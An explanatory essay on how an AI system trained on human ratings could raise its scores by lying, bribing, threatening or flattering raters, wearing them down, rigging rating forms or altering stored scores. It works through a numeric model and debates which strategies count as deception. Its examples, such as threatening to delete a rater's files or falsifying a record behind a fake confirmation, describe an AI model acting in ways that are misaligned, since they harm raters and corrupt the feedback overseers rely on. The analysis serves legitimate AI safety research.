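# Winning favorable human ratings through bribery, coercion, flattery and interface exploits

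## How a rating is produced and where an agent can act on it

Many AI systems learn from ratings that people give their work. A person reads an answer, or watches a robot attempt a task, and rates it. The developer then adjusts the system to make highly rated behavior more common. A system can earn higher ratings by doing better work or by misleading the person about the work. It can also raise the rating without changing the person's opinion of the work, by bribing, threatening, flattering or wearing down the person, or by changing the form or file that holds the rating.

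Writers on AI safety disagree about whether to call such strategies deception and whether safeguards against deception would also stop them. Much of that disagreement is about where each strategy takes effect between the finished work and the stored score.

### Why developers use human ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a way to handle problems that are hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. RLHF turns those preferences into a training signal in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model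 toward answers that score well.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and code, a program can often grade the answers, and AI models supply much of the feedback that once came from people. Human ratings are still valuable. Academic work finds that AI-generated preference data performs about as well as human data, according to Lambert, but the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

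Some raters are paid annotators and others are ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to the signals used in training. A user who clicks a thumb has usually just been talking to the system, which gives the system far more room to influence the click than it would have over a rating from someone it had not talked to. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that when a human supervisor gives the feedback, undue influence is easier to avoid in a task with inanimate objects than in one that requires conversation with the supervisor.

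### From the work to the reward

The rater is the person whose score or approval developers use to train, select or reward an AI system. Six quantities lie along the way from the work to the training signal:

1. Quality: how good the work actually is.
2. Observation: what the rater sees of it.
3. Belief about quality: what the rater privately thinks of the work.
4. Report: the score the rater chooses to give.
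5. Recorded rating: the score that the system stores and uses.
6. Reward: the number that training pushes the AI system to raise.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of the early steps. They describe behavior by its features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball, and attach to each feature ω a weight R(ω) for how much the evaluator likes it. The true value of the behavior is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by their weights. The evaluator has only an observation o, however, and forms from it a belief ε about how strongly each feature was present. The feedback is therefore

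G(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω), summed over all features ω.

In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and approved. In the formula, the true strength of "grasped the ball" was then zero, while the believed strength was high. The evaluators' values were sound, and they reported what they believed.

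The formula derives feedback directly from belief, with no term for what the evaluator might gain or lose by giving one answer rather than another. Real reports depend on more than opinion, so belief and report need separate places in the chain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to change the preferences people expressed without changing what they valued. Showing subjects extra figures, training them to follow a particular rule, and rewording the question each had a significant effect in at least some conditions. The paper also cites earlier work in which annotators who thought their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

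The feedback a person gives can differ from the feedback the system records. In the formal model behind REALab, a simulated test environment from Kumar and colleagues, a feedback provider issues the true feedback and the AI system receives a possibly corrupted version of it. The simulation stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in a room. One system that learned from the stored reward ignored the apples it was there to collect and moved the blocks instead, which changed the reward without changing the feedback provider's judgment. Kumar and colleagues use "corruption" broadly, to cover changes in a user's mind as well as changes to a stored value.

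In the last step, the recorded rating becomes the reward, either directly or through a reward model. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) writes the second arrangement as R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1}). The reward at step i is the reward model's score for the current situation S_i, after training on all the earlier feedback D. A single bought or altered rating can thus affect the reward for later work, even if no one was bribed over that work.

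### The chain as a diagram

An agent here is a system that chooses actions to maximize some quantity. A causal influence diagram is a graph of the agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the quantity it maximizes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses squares for decisions, diamonds for the quantity to maximize, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

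*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A recommender system chooses which posts to show (square), the posts affect the user's opinions (circle), and posts and opinions together affect clicks (diamond). The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but the system can also get more clicks by using posts to change the user's opinions and make the user more predictable.

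The rating chain takes the same form. A square on the left represents what the agent does, and a diamond on the right represents its reward. Five circles in a row between them represent quality, observation, belief about quality, report and recorded rating. An arrow connects each shape to the next. The developer intends the agent's action to affect its reward along this path.

Three more circles below the row represent the consequences the rater expects from each score, the effort the rater puts into judging, and the rater's mood. The agent's square has an arrow to each of them, and each has an arrow up to the report. Effort and mood also have arrows to belief, since a tired or charmed rater may judge the work differently, not just score it differently. Three further arrows run from the square to observation, belief and the recorded rating, bypassing quality.

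Every circle in this drawing lies on some path from the agent's decision to its reward. That is the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive, meaning an incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises what the agent maximizes. The incentive cannot exist without such a path, but a path shows only that influencing the variable might increase the reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may never act on an incentive because it lacks the data, training or capacity, and that a system with little power over people gains little by trying to influence them. They still expect RLHF without constraints on behavior to reward winning approval "by any means possible".

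The diagram treats a language model as maximizing its reward, which is partly a fiction because the model usually receives no reward after training. Everitt and colleagues defend the fiction by arguing that the system still acts "as if" it were optimizing its training reward, so incentives are useful for predicting what it does. They also let the modeler split or merge variables. Their own diagram for reward modeling puts everything between the agent's behavior and the feedback into one process, which is too coarse to distinguish a lie from a bribe.

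### Where each strategy enters

Lies act on what the rater observes or on what the rater believes. Deception is, roughly, intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. It raises the score by making the rater think the work is better than it is. The video of the robot hand misled people at the observation stage, whether or not anything like intent was involved. A rater who sees everything can still form a false belief. Carroll and colleagues note that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the tone fools labelers into approving incorrect answers.

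An agent bribes a rater by offering a benefit that depends on the score. The rater can still judge the work as accurately as before, but now has a reason to record a different score. The benefit need not be money. For example, an assistant might offer to finish another chore first in exchange for five stars.

Coercion acts on the same part of the diagram, using a threat to leave the rater only one acceptable score. Carroll and colleagues, drawing on the philosophical literature, define coercion as reducing a target's acceptable choices to one. On this definition, coercion leaves the victim's ability to decide intact and depends on it, because the victim has good reason to choose the remaining option, as when a rater gives full marks to stop an agent from deleting her files.

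Exhaustion reduces the effort a rater puts into judging. An agent might overwhelm the rater with long answers, or reopen every low score for discussion until the rater stops giving low scores. This may affect what the rater believes, since a tired person checks less. It also affects what the rater reports, when someone who still thinks the work is poor no longer finds it worth the trouble to say so. Even without an agent trying to tire anyone, how repetitive labeling shifts a labeler's preferences is a question Lambert lists as open.

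Flattery is harder to place because it can change the rating alone or also change the rater's belief about quality. Praise for the rater's intelligence may improve their mood and earn a generous score for work they still think is mediocre. Repeating the rater's own opinions back with praise may convince them that the answer is good. An observer cannot tell from a thumbs-up which effect produced it. OpenAI reported that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

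Interface exploits raise the recorded rating through the rating form, its defaults, or the way ratings are displayed or stored. Defaults alone can have a large effect. Carroll and colleagues cite organ-donor forms, on which many more people register when they must opt out rather than opt in, because of inertia and the mental effort of changing a preset choice. A rater can still override a changed default, but a change to the stored score comes after the rater has finished. Kumar and colleagues compare swapping in a rating mechanism that always returns the maximum with nudging a user's average score by steering their attention. They think the swap is probably easier to prevent in advance and also the more attractive target for any system that searches for high feedback.

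Some researchers group all of these under feedback tampering, an agent's improper influence on the feedback that trains it. The label is convenient, but a developer can't tell from it which path of influence to block.

### A worked example

The following example is the author's own. Scores run from 1 to 5. The rater privately believes that the work deserves b = 2, and chooses the score r that makes

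−(r − b)² + t·r

as large as possible. The first term is the discomfort of giving a score that differs from one's opinion, and it grows with the square of the gap. In the second term, t is a payment per star. The derivative with respect to r is −2(r − b) + t, and setting it to zero gives

r = b + t/2.

Without payment, the rater gives an honest rating of 2. A lie that raises b to 5 produces a rating of 5, and so does a bribe of t = 6 that leaves b at 2.

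Suppose the agent threatens to penalize any score below 5. If the rater's honest score is 2, giving a 5 causes discomfort of (5 − 2)² = 9. Giving the honest 2 avoids that discomfort but brings the penalty, so the rater gives in if the penalty exceeds 9. The same calculation applies when a form arrives with a 5 already filled in, except that the effort of changing the score replaces the penalty.

| Strategy | Belief about quality | Report | Recorded rating | Condition |
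|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Lie | 5 | 5 | 5 | The rater believes it |
| Bribe | 2 | 5 | 5 | Payment of 6 per star |
| Threat | 2 | 5 | 5 | Cost of a lower score exceeds 9 |
| Prefilled score | 2 | 5, by leaving it | 5 | Changing it costs more than 9 |
| Altered record | 2 | 2 | 5 | None; the rater makes no choice |

A single payment of slightly more than 9, made only for a rating of 5, would work as well as the payment per star. The bribe and the threat then have the same threshold, but the bribed rater ends up slightly better off than if the agent had made no offer, while the threatened rater ends up worse off by 9.

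We can model exhaustion by assuming that a tired rater cares a third as much about accuracy, which changes the first term to −(r − b)²/3. The best score is now b + 3t/2, so the payment needed for a 5 falls from 6 to 2 per star. The threshold for threats and prefilled scores falls from 9 to 3. With no payment, threat or default, the tired rater still gives a 2, so in this model fatigue doesn't raise scores by itself but reduces the pressure needed to raise them. Flattery that only improves the rater's mood acts like a small payment because it adds a little pleasure per star, while flattery that persuades raises b.

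Someone who sees only the recorded 5 cannot tell what caused it. Even if the record was not altered, any combination of b and t with b + t/2 = 5 would produce that score. A training process that treats the score as the rater's opinion will count the work as excellent in all five cases.

### Beliefs about quality and beliefs about consequences

Bribes and threats change the rater's beliefs about the consequences of giving a score, not about the quality of the work. A bribe works only if the rater expects to be paid, and a threat works only if the rater expects the agent to carry it out. In the example, the offer changes what the rater expects to receive for each extra star and leaves b at 2.

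Even when nobody is pressuring them, raters routinely hold beliefs about things other than the work in front of them that bear on their ratings. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect the preferences they give. For example, a labeler might prefer the shorter of two paths if they assume the agent will follow it without error after training, but switch to the longer one on learning that it won't.

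The distinction also helps with false promises. An agent that offers payment for a 5 and never pays has deceived the rater about the money, but the rater still thinks the work deserves a 2.

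## The view that these strategies are not deception, because the rater is not misled

A rater who takes money for a 5 while privately thinking the work deserves a 2 has an accurate opinion of the work and knows about the money. On this view, if nobody has misled her about either, nobody has deceived her, however improper the payment was. Someone who holds the view can still condemn bribery and threats. The view is only that they differ in kind from deception, because they work on a person who knows the facts. Whether the agent deceives the people who later rely on the score is a separate question.

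### Deception requires a false belief

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception in this sense has to succeed, so an agent that lies about its work does not deceive a rater who sees through the lie. Many philosophers, though not all, also exclude honest mistakes. On their view, a system that passes on a false claim it believes misleads the rater but does not deceive her.

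Under this definition, deception can use any means. Someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday, to catch a thief, deceives without saying a word. True statements can also deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She answers that her ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a computer-game character that relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time. So the case for excluding bribery does not depend on a definition that counts only lies as deception.

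Philosophers have proposed several amendments to the traditional definition, and some of them matter for ratings:

- The deceiver need not think the claim false. A man with no opinion about a bridge deceives a woman if he convinces her that it is safe and it turns out to be dangerous.
- The deceiver may keep an existing false belief alive, where the person would otherwise have given it up.
- The false belief must rest on evidence that the deceiver has arranged. Planting a belief with a drug or an electric shock is then not deception.
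- Making someone lose a true belief, or preventing them from gaining one, also counts. Critics reply that this only keeps the person ignorant, and ignorance is not the same as error.
- Letting someone fall into error counts too and, on the widest definition, so does misleading them by accident.

All of these definitions concern what the target believes or fails to believe. If an agent makes a genuine offer to pay a rater, and the rater still thinks the work deserves a 2, the agent has not deceived the rater under any of them, even the broadest.

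Definitions written for AI systems lead to the same result. Researchers often leave the term undefined. Starace and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and found no formal definition in 39% of them. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as signals from a system that lead the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and then to act in ways that benefit the system, regardless of whether the system can have intentions. A bribed rater acts in the system's favor without forming an incorrect belief. Park and colleagues also make the systematic production of false beliefs essential, though they apply the word widely, to sycophancy, bluffing and cheating on evaluations, among other things. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes their definition but classifies many of their examples of malicious use as persuasion and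 manipulation instead.

There is also a reason to exclude these strategies from deception that does not depend on how anyone uses the word. Suppose a rater gives a 5 because an agent has hidden a flaw in its work. If a colleague shows her the flaw, her score falls to 2. A bribed rater already knows about the flaw, so learning more about it doesn't change her score. More knowledge can even help the briber, since a rater who can verify that the money exists has more reason to take it.

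Threats also work better on an informed victim. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on modeling the benefits and harms of AI, describes coercion as often involving a threat to leave someone worse off. In one of its examples, an older adult accepts unwanted surveillance because she knows that another person will otherwise withhold resources she depends on.

### A test based on behavior

Philosophical definitions of deception leave open how an outsider could establish what a rater believes. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a version that refers only to behavior. They state it for structural causal games, which extend causal influence diagrams to several agents. Each agent has its own decisions and utility, and the game specifies the probabilities that connect the variables.

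The first example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees that choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

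The signaller does best by always defending. A weak signaller that defends earns 2, because the target leaves it alone. If it retreated, it would earn only 1, because the target attacks anyone who retreats. The target does best by leaving defenders alone, since nine in ten signallers are strong.

Sahbane and colleagues then ask what the target believes when it faces a weak signaller that defends. On their test, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

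The definition of intention also does not depend on the agent's internal workings. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to some other policy once the outcome was guaranteed. A weak signaller would retreat if it were certain to escape attack, because retreating suits it better, so by this definition it defends in order to prevent the attack.

The paper lists three conditions for deception. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

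1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition; and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The weak signaller meets all three. In a rating game, T is the rater, her decision is the score, and S is the AI system that produced the work.

### What a forced 5 reveals

Suppose an agent threatens a penalty for any score below 5. In the worked example, a rater's discomfort at misreporting is the square of the gap between her score and her opinion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the discomfort is at most (5 − 1)² = 16. A rater facing a penalty above 16 will therefore give a 5 whatever she thinks of the work.

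By the behavioral test, the rater believes the work deserves a 5 only if she acts as though she had observed this to be true and would have acted differently had she observed it to be false. She meets the first condition because she gives a 5, but she fails the second because she would have given a 5 anyway. Her score therefore does not express a belief that the work is excellent. Since she has no false belief about quality, the agent has not deceived her about it.

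A milder threat leaves a little information in the score. With a penalty of 10, a rater who thinks the work deserves a 1 gives it a 1 and accepts the penalty, because giving a 5 would cause a discomfort of 16. Raters with any higher opinion of the work give the 5. A forced 5 therefore indicates that the rater believes the work is better than a 1, and that belief is true if the work is really a 2.

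Supporters of the view should admit that the test can miss a successful deception when applied to the score alone. Under a threat large enough to force a 5 from everyone, the score does not show whether the rater's belief is true or false. An agent could combine the threat with a lie about its work, and she would give a 5 whether or not she believed the lie.

An investigator would need to look at a decision that the threat does not affect, such as whether the rater uses the work herself. If she relies on it more than she would rely on mediocre work, the lie has succeeded. The forced score therefore gives the view only limited support. It is not evidence that the agent deceived her about quality, but it does not rule out that the agent lied to her as well as threatening her.

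### How a bribed 3 can look like a false belief

An observer who knows about a small bribe can still infer the rater's opinion from the score. Under the worked example's formula, r = b + t/2, a payment of 2 per star raises every score by one. For simplicity, suppose the work must be either a 2 or a 3.

| What the rater observes | Score without payment | Score at 2 per star |
|---|---|---|
| The work is a 2 | 2 | 3 |
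| The work is a 3 | 3 | 4 |

The work is a 2, and the rater sees that it is, but with the payment on offer she gives it a 3. The last column shows that she would give a 3 after observing a 2, and a 4 after observing a 3. The test therefore gives the correct result, that she believes the work is a 2.

An analyst who leaves the payment out of the model can use only the middle column, where a score of 3 matches the behavior of someone who has observed a 3. The analyst therefore concludes that the rater believes "this is a 3". Because the agent wanted the higher score and knows that the work is a 2, all three conditions for deception appear to hold, and the analyst wrongly reports deception. Lang and Forré's feedback formula has no term for payments, so it can lead to the same error.

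An observer who knows about the payment can tell a bribed rating from the rating of someone who has been fooled. This answers the argument that bribery is a form of deception because the two ratings are indistinguishable. However, larger payments make the score less informative about the rater's opinion. At 8 per star or more, even a rater who thinks the work deserves a 1 gives a 5, so her score reveals as little about her opinion as one given under a severe threat.

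### A mistake that the agent did not cause

The three listed conditions can give the wrong answer even when the model includes the payment. Suppose the work deserves 2 stars, but the rater misread the task before the agent did anything and thinks it deserves 3. The agent pays her 2 per star, and she gives it 4 stars.

The agent intentionally caused the rater's decision, since it would have kept its money if the 4 had been guaranteed. She falsely believes the work is a 3, because she gives the 4 she would give after observing a 3, and would have given a 3 after observing a 2. The agent knows the work is a 2, so it does not share her belief. The case meets all three conditions, yet the agent has only bought one extra star. Without the payment, she would have given a 3 and been just as mistaken.

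The conditions require the agent to cause the decision and the target to hold a false belief, but they do not require the agent to cause the belief. This omission does not matter in the war game, because the signaller can change what the target does only by changing what it believes. A briber, however, can also change the decision by offering a reward. Sahbane and colleagues' algorithm for detecting deception in a game checks the same conditions, so it would make the same mistake about this rater.

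The prose definition at the start of their account fixes the flaw. It defines deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. The payment does not meet this definition because it caused no belief about the work. A formal version could compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had offered nothing. If the rater would have held the same false belief anyway, the agent did not cause it.

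The case is harder if the rater had planned to check the work again before scoring, but takes the money and doesn't bother. The payment then helps to preserve her mistake. If the agent wanted that result, it deceives her under the amended definition that covers helping a false belief persist, but not under the version that requires arranged evidence, because money is not evidence about the work. An agent that notices her mistake and says nothing might also deceive her by omission, on the broad account of the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan. But in that case the silence deceives her, and it would do so without any payment.

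### Coercion removes options and manipulation impairs reasoning

Those who say that threats are not deception can classify them as coercion instead. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions and distinguishes it from both persuasion and manipulation. Coercion makes consent invalid, and it usually removes or reduces the victim's blame for what they do. Similarly, a forced rating of 5 does not seem to count as approval, and the rater who gives it seems to bear little blame for its inaccuracy.

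Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which leaves the victim's judgment intact, so a threat can work without a false belief. Joseph Raz draws a similar distinction in describing manipulation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle quotes Raz's claim that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but corrupts the way the person reaches decisions.

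The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion uses the term more narrowly than everyday speech does, excluding mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. An assistant that pleads for a good score, or acts hurt by a bad one, is not coercing the rater in this sense.

Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle groups most accounts under three headings:

- Bypassing or undermining reason, for example through influence that the target does not notice.
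- Trickery, which gives the target a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or some other faulty state of mind.
- Pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail.

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since manipulation need not create false beliefs. A strategy that is not deception may therefore still be manipulation.

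Most people would call nagging manipulative, even though it is neither hidden nor a trick, because the target knows exactly what the other person wants. Noggle mentions Michael Cholbi's suggestion that wearing down people's resistance can leave them with intentions that do not reflect their considered values. In Noggle's own theory, manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and pressure does this by getting people to act against their better judgment. He concedes that this part of the theory may not convince everyone, but it fits the case of a tired rater who gives a 5 to end an argument while still believing that the work deserves a 2 and that she ought to say so.

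Some deception researchers distinguish less sharply between deceiving people and influencing them in other ways. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers from fields including cybersecurity, marketing and psychology examined 21 factors known to contribute to the deception of people. Five seemed mainly to conceal the truth, six to create false beliefs, and the other ten, including urgency and scarcity, to trigger hasty action. An agent that tells a rater she has seconds left to submit a score may be using urgency to stop her from finding an error, or to get a score she would not give on reflection. Supporters of the view would call this deception only if it left her with a false belief. The workshop's results suggest that a single tactic can serve both purposes, so an observer may have trouble telling whether the rater was misled or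 only rushed.

Pressure can also work by making one of the target's choices slightly less attractive. Noggle describes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is the best course, but does so to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor has altered the patient's options, since refusing would now strain their relationship, but he has not altered the patient's information about the drug. A user who gives an assistant five stars because it becomes unpleasant after low scores is in a similar position.

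### Why bribery is harder to classify

Unlike a bribe, a threat makes the rater worse off than she was. But whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what would have happened without it. For example, an assistant might propose to finish another chore first in exchange for five stars. This is an offer if the assistant would not otherwise have done the chore first. If the user was already entitled to that, the assistant is threatening to withhold it.

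The size of an offer may also affect whether it is coercive. Charles Culver and Michael Kligman, whom Noggle also discusses, hold that coercion, unlike manipulative pressure, involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. A large enough bribe could arguably qualify, though philosophers disagree about whether an especially enticing offer can coerce. Joel Feinberg, by contrast, ranked ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, and put enticement near the gentle end, between persuasion and simple requests. None of these positions implies that an enticing offer causes false beliefs.

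Recent work on AI has no obvious category for bribery. Carroll and colleagues sort influence by awareness and assent. A person who is aware of the influence is persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not, while influence that escapes her awareness may be manipulation. By these criteria, a rater who knowingly accepts a bribe has been persuaded, although nobody has persuaded her of anything about the work. A rater who gives in to nagging has been coerced, which conflicts with Noggle, who counts nagging as manipulation, and with the narrower definition of coercion, which excludes wheedling. The scheme separates hidden influence from open influence well but is less useful for distinguishing kinds of open influence.

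For an experiment with more than 10,000 people, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behavior. This includes rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. They define coercion as forcibly restricting a person's options, nudging as changing how choices are presented, and deception as a type of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

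A plain bribe counts as persuasion in their broad sense, because it aims to change behavior. It is hardly rational persuasion about the work, since the payment gives the rater no evidence of quality. It isn't clearly manipulation either, because she can still reason well about whether to accept, so the best label for it is bribery.

### Cases that mix deception with something else

Deception is always about a particular proposition. An agent may tell the truth about its work but lie about money, consequences, the rater herself or the rating form. An investigator who asks only whether the rater has a false belief about quality will miss many cases where the agent has lied to her. The following table separates the question of whether she has a false belief about quality from the question of whether the agent has lied to her.

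| Strategy | False belief about the work | False belief about something else | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the work | Yes | None needed | Deception |
| Genuine bribe | No | No | Bribery |
| Promise the agent does not mean to keep | No | Yes, about payment | Attempted purchase of a score by deception |
| Genuine threat | No | No | Coercion |
| Bluffed threat | No | Yes, about consequences | Coercion by deception |
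| Exhaustion | Possible, if the rater stops checking | No | Manipulation by pressure |
| Sincere praise of the rater | No, if it only improves her mood | No | Charm, which some accounts count as manipulation |
| Insincere praise of the rater | No, if it only improves her mood | Yes, if she believes it | Deception about the rater |
| Prefilled score | No | No, if the form is clear | Nudge |
| Misleading display | No | Yes, about the score she is giving | Deception about the report |
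| Altered record | No | Possible, about what the system stored | Interface exploit, with deception in some cases |

In a bluffed threat, the agent says it will delete the rater's files if she gives less than a 5, but it neither can nor intends to. She gives a 5 because she believes the threat. If she had observed that it was empty, she would have given a 2. The behavioral test therefore finds a false belief, provided the investigator applies it to the claim about the files. Sahbane and colleagues' algorithm takes the proposition as an input, so a user who enters only "the work deserves a 5" will not detect the bluff. The bluff still coerces her, because she believes she has only one acceptable choice.

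Whether a promise of money is deceptive depends on what the agent expected when it made the promise. A promise it never meant to keep is deception about the money, but if it meant to pay and something later prevented it, the traditional definition counts this as a mistake. A language model may fall between these cases, because it may offer a tip it has no means of paying while nothing in its behavior suggests a belief either way about whether the money will arrive. The traditional definition requires the model to know or believe that the promise is false. The amendment illustrated by the bridge requires only that the model does not believe the promise is true, and would count the offer as deception if the rater believed it and the money never came.

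Whether insincere praise deceives the rater depends on how she takes it. If an agent tells her that she has unusually good judgment, and she believes it although the agent does not, the agent has deceived her about herself, though perhaps not about the work. If she recognizes the remark as a courtesy, it is closer to what Mahon calls a polite untruth, such as a servant telling an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home." Neither side expects anyone to take the words literally. She may still enjoy the compliment and round her score up.

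Praise can also mislead the rater about the agent's opinion. An assistant that calls her plan brilliant may leave her thinking that it has assessed the plan and found it good. If she then gives a high score to an answer that endorses the plan, because she thinks the endorsement is sound, the praise has deceived her about the answer's quality. Someone who holds this view has no reason to deny that this is ordinary deception about the work. Even if the praise is sincere, the agent can use it to charm her into wanting to please it, which is the first tactic on Noggle's list of things people call manipulation.

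Some changes to the rating form mislead the rater and others do not. A clearly labeled form with a 5 already filled in gives the rater no false information, so it is a nudge. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that choosing one presentation over another is not manipulative, because a choice has to be presented in some way. Noggle answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse him. Similarly, the need for some default does not excuse an agent that picks the one most favorable to itself. Making a low score needlessly difficult to enter is an example of what Cass Sunstein calls "sludge", and it too can work without giving the rater a false belief.

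A form that misrepresents which score the rater is choosing does deceive her. She judges the work to be a 2 and means to report a 2, but the display leads her to select a 4. The agent deceives her without saying anything false, just as someone can deceive people by wearing a police uniform. Her false belief is about the score she reported, and her opinion of the work is as accurate as before.

If the agent alters the stored score after the rater has finished, it has not influenced her decision to give a 2, so the case does not meet Sahbane and colleagues' requirement that the agent cause the target's decision. She probably still believes that the system holds a 2. The agent has made that belief false by changing the record, without giving her any reason to believe it. If the agent also shows her a confirmation with the original 2 on it so that she will not look further, it has arranged evidence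 for a false belief and deceived her about the record.

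## The view that all influence on ratings is one problem

Many researchers who study how AI systems learn from reward give little weight to whether a bribe, a threat or a forged record counts as deception. If an agent maximizes its recorded rating, it benefits from any increase, whatever the cause. If developers block one method, the agent still has the same reason to find another. On this view, developers should treat improper influence on ratings as a single problem and remove the agent's reason for it, without first working out what the rater believes.

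### Early warnings

The warning predates RLHF. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run exactly. AIXI treats every program consistent with its experience as a possible description of the world, giving shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. A person who gives those rewards is another part of the world, and the total doesn't depend on why she gives them.

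Near the end of the paper, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by threatening them". He expected this to be possible for any intelligence superior to humans, not only for AIXI. If there were no human it could manipulate, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly. Hutter thought it would probably resist because of the long-term consequences, much as most people avoid hard drugs. His *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) again lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the questions that deserve attention before anyone releases an AIXI robot into society.

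In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) cites Hutter's warning and applies it to his own 2001 proposal that AI systems learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it to reinforce their behavior. Such an agent could increase its rewards by changing the people. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that earns rewards by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the rewards keep coming whether or not it helps.

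*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) notes that something physical has to compute every reward. Even the score in a board game depends on a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. The paper describes this as particularly concerning when a person helps determine the reward, "giving the agent incentive to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". The same paragraph thus treats coercing a person and tampering with a sensor as examples of the same failure.

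A more recent restatement, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that an agent that satisfies requests earns the maximum reward only when it succeeds, whereas one that controls its own reward can have the maximum at every step. People might notice the tampering and intervene, so a capable agent would have reason to behave well until it could tamper safely. All of these arguments concern an agent that actually maximizes reward, and whether training produces such an agent is a separate question.

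### An incentive to control whatever moves the rating

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues turn the warning into a definition that applies to any variable. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages are conditional on what the agent knows when it decides. U is what the agent maximizes, here the recorded rating. U_{X_d} is the value U would have if X alone took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else followed the agent's actual choice.

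In the worked example of the bribe, the rater thinks the work deserves a 2, and the agent can offer her either 6 per star or nothing. Suppose the money costs the agent nothing, so it makes the offer and gets a 5. If only the payment she expects reverted to what it would be without the offer, the score would fall to 2, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on her expectations about payment. If only her belief about quality reverted, the score would stay at 5, because she believes the work is a 2 with or without the offer. The agent therefore has no such incentive on that belief.

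If the agent could tell a convincing lie instead, the results would be reversed, but the incentive would be of the same kind. Beliefs have no special status in the definition. Everitt and colleagues mention the AI researcher Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer. They interpret manipulating the overseer as an incentive on the overseer's behavior, which would include giving a 5 for any reason.

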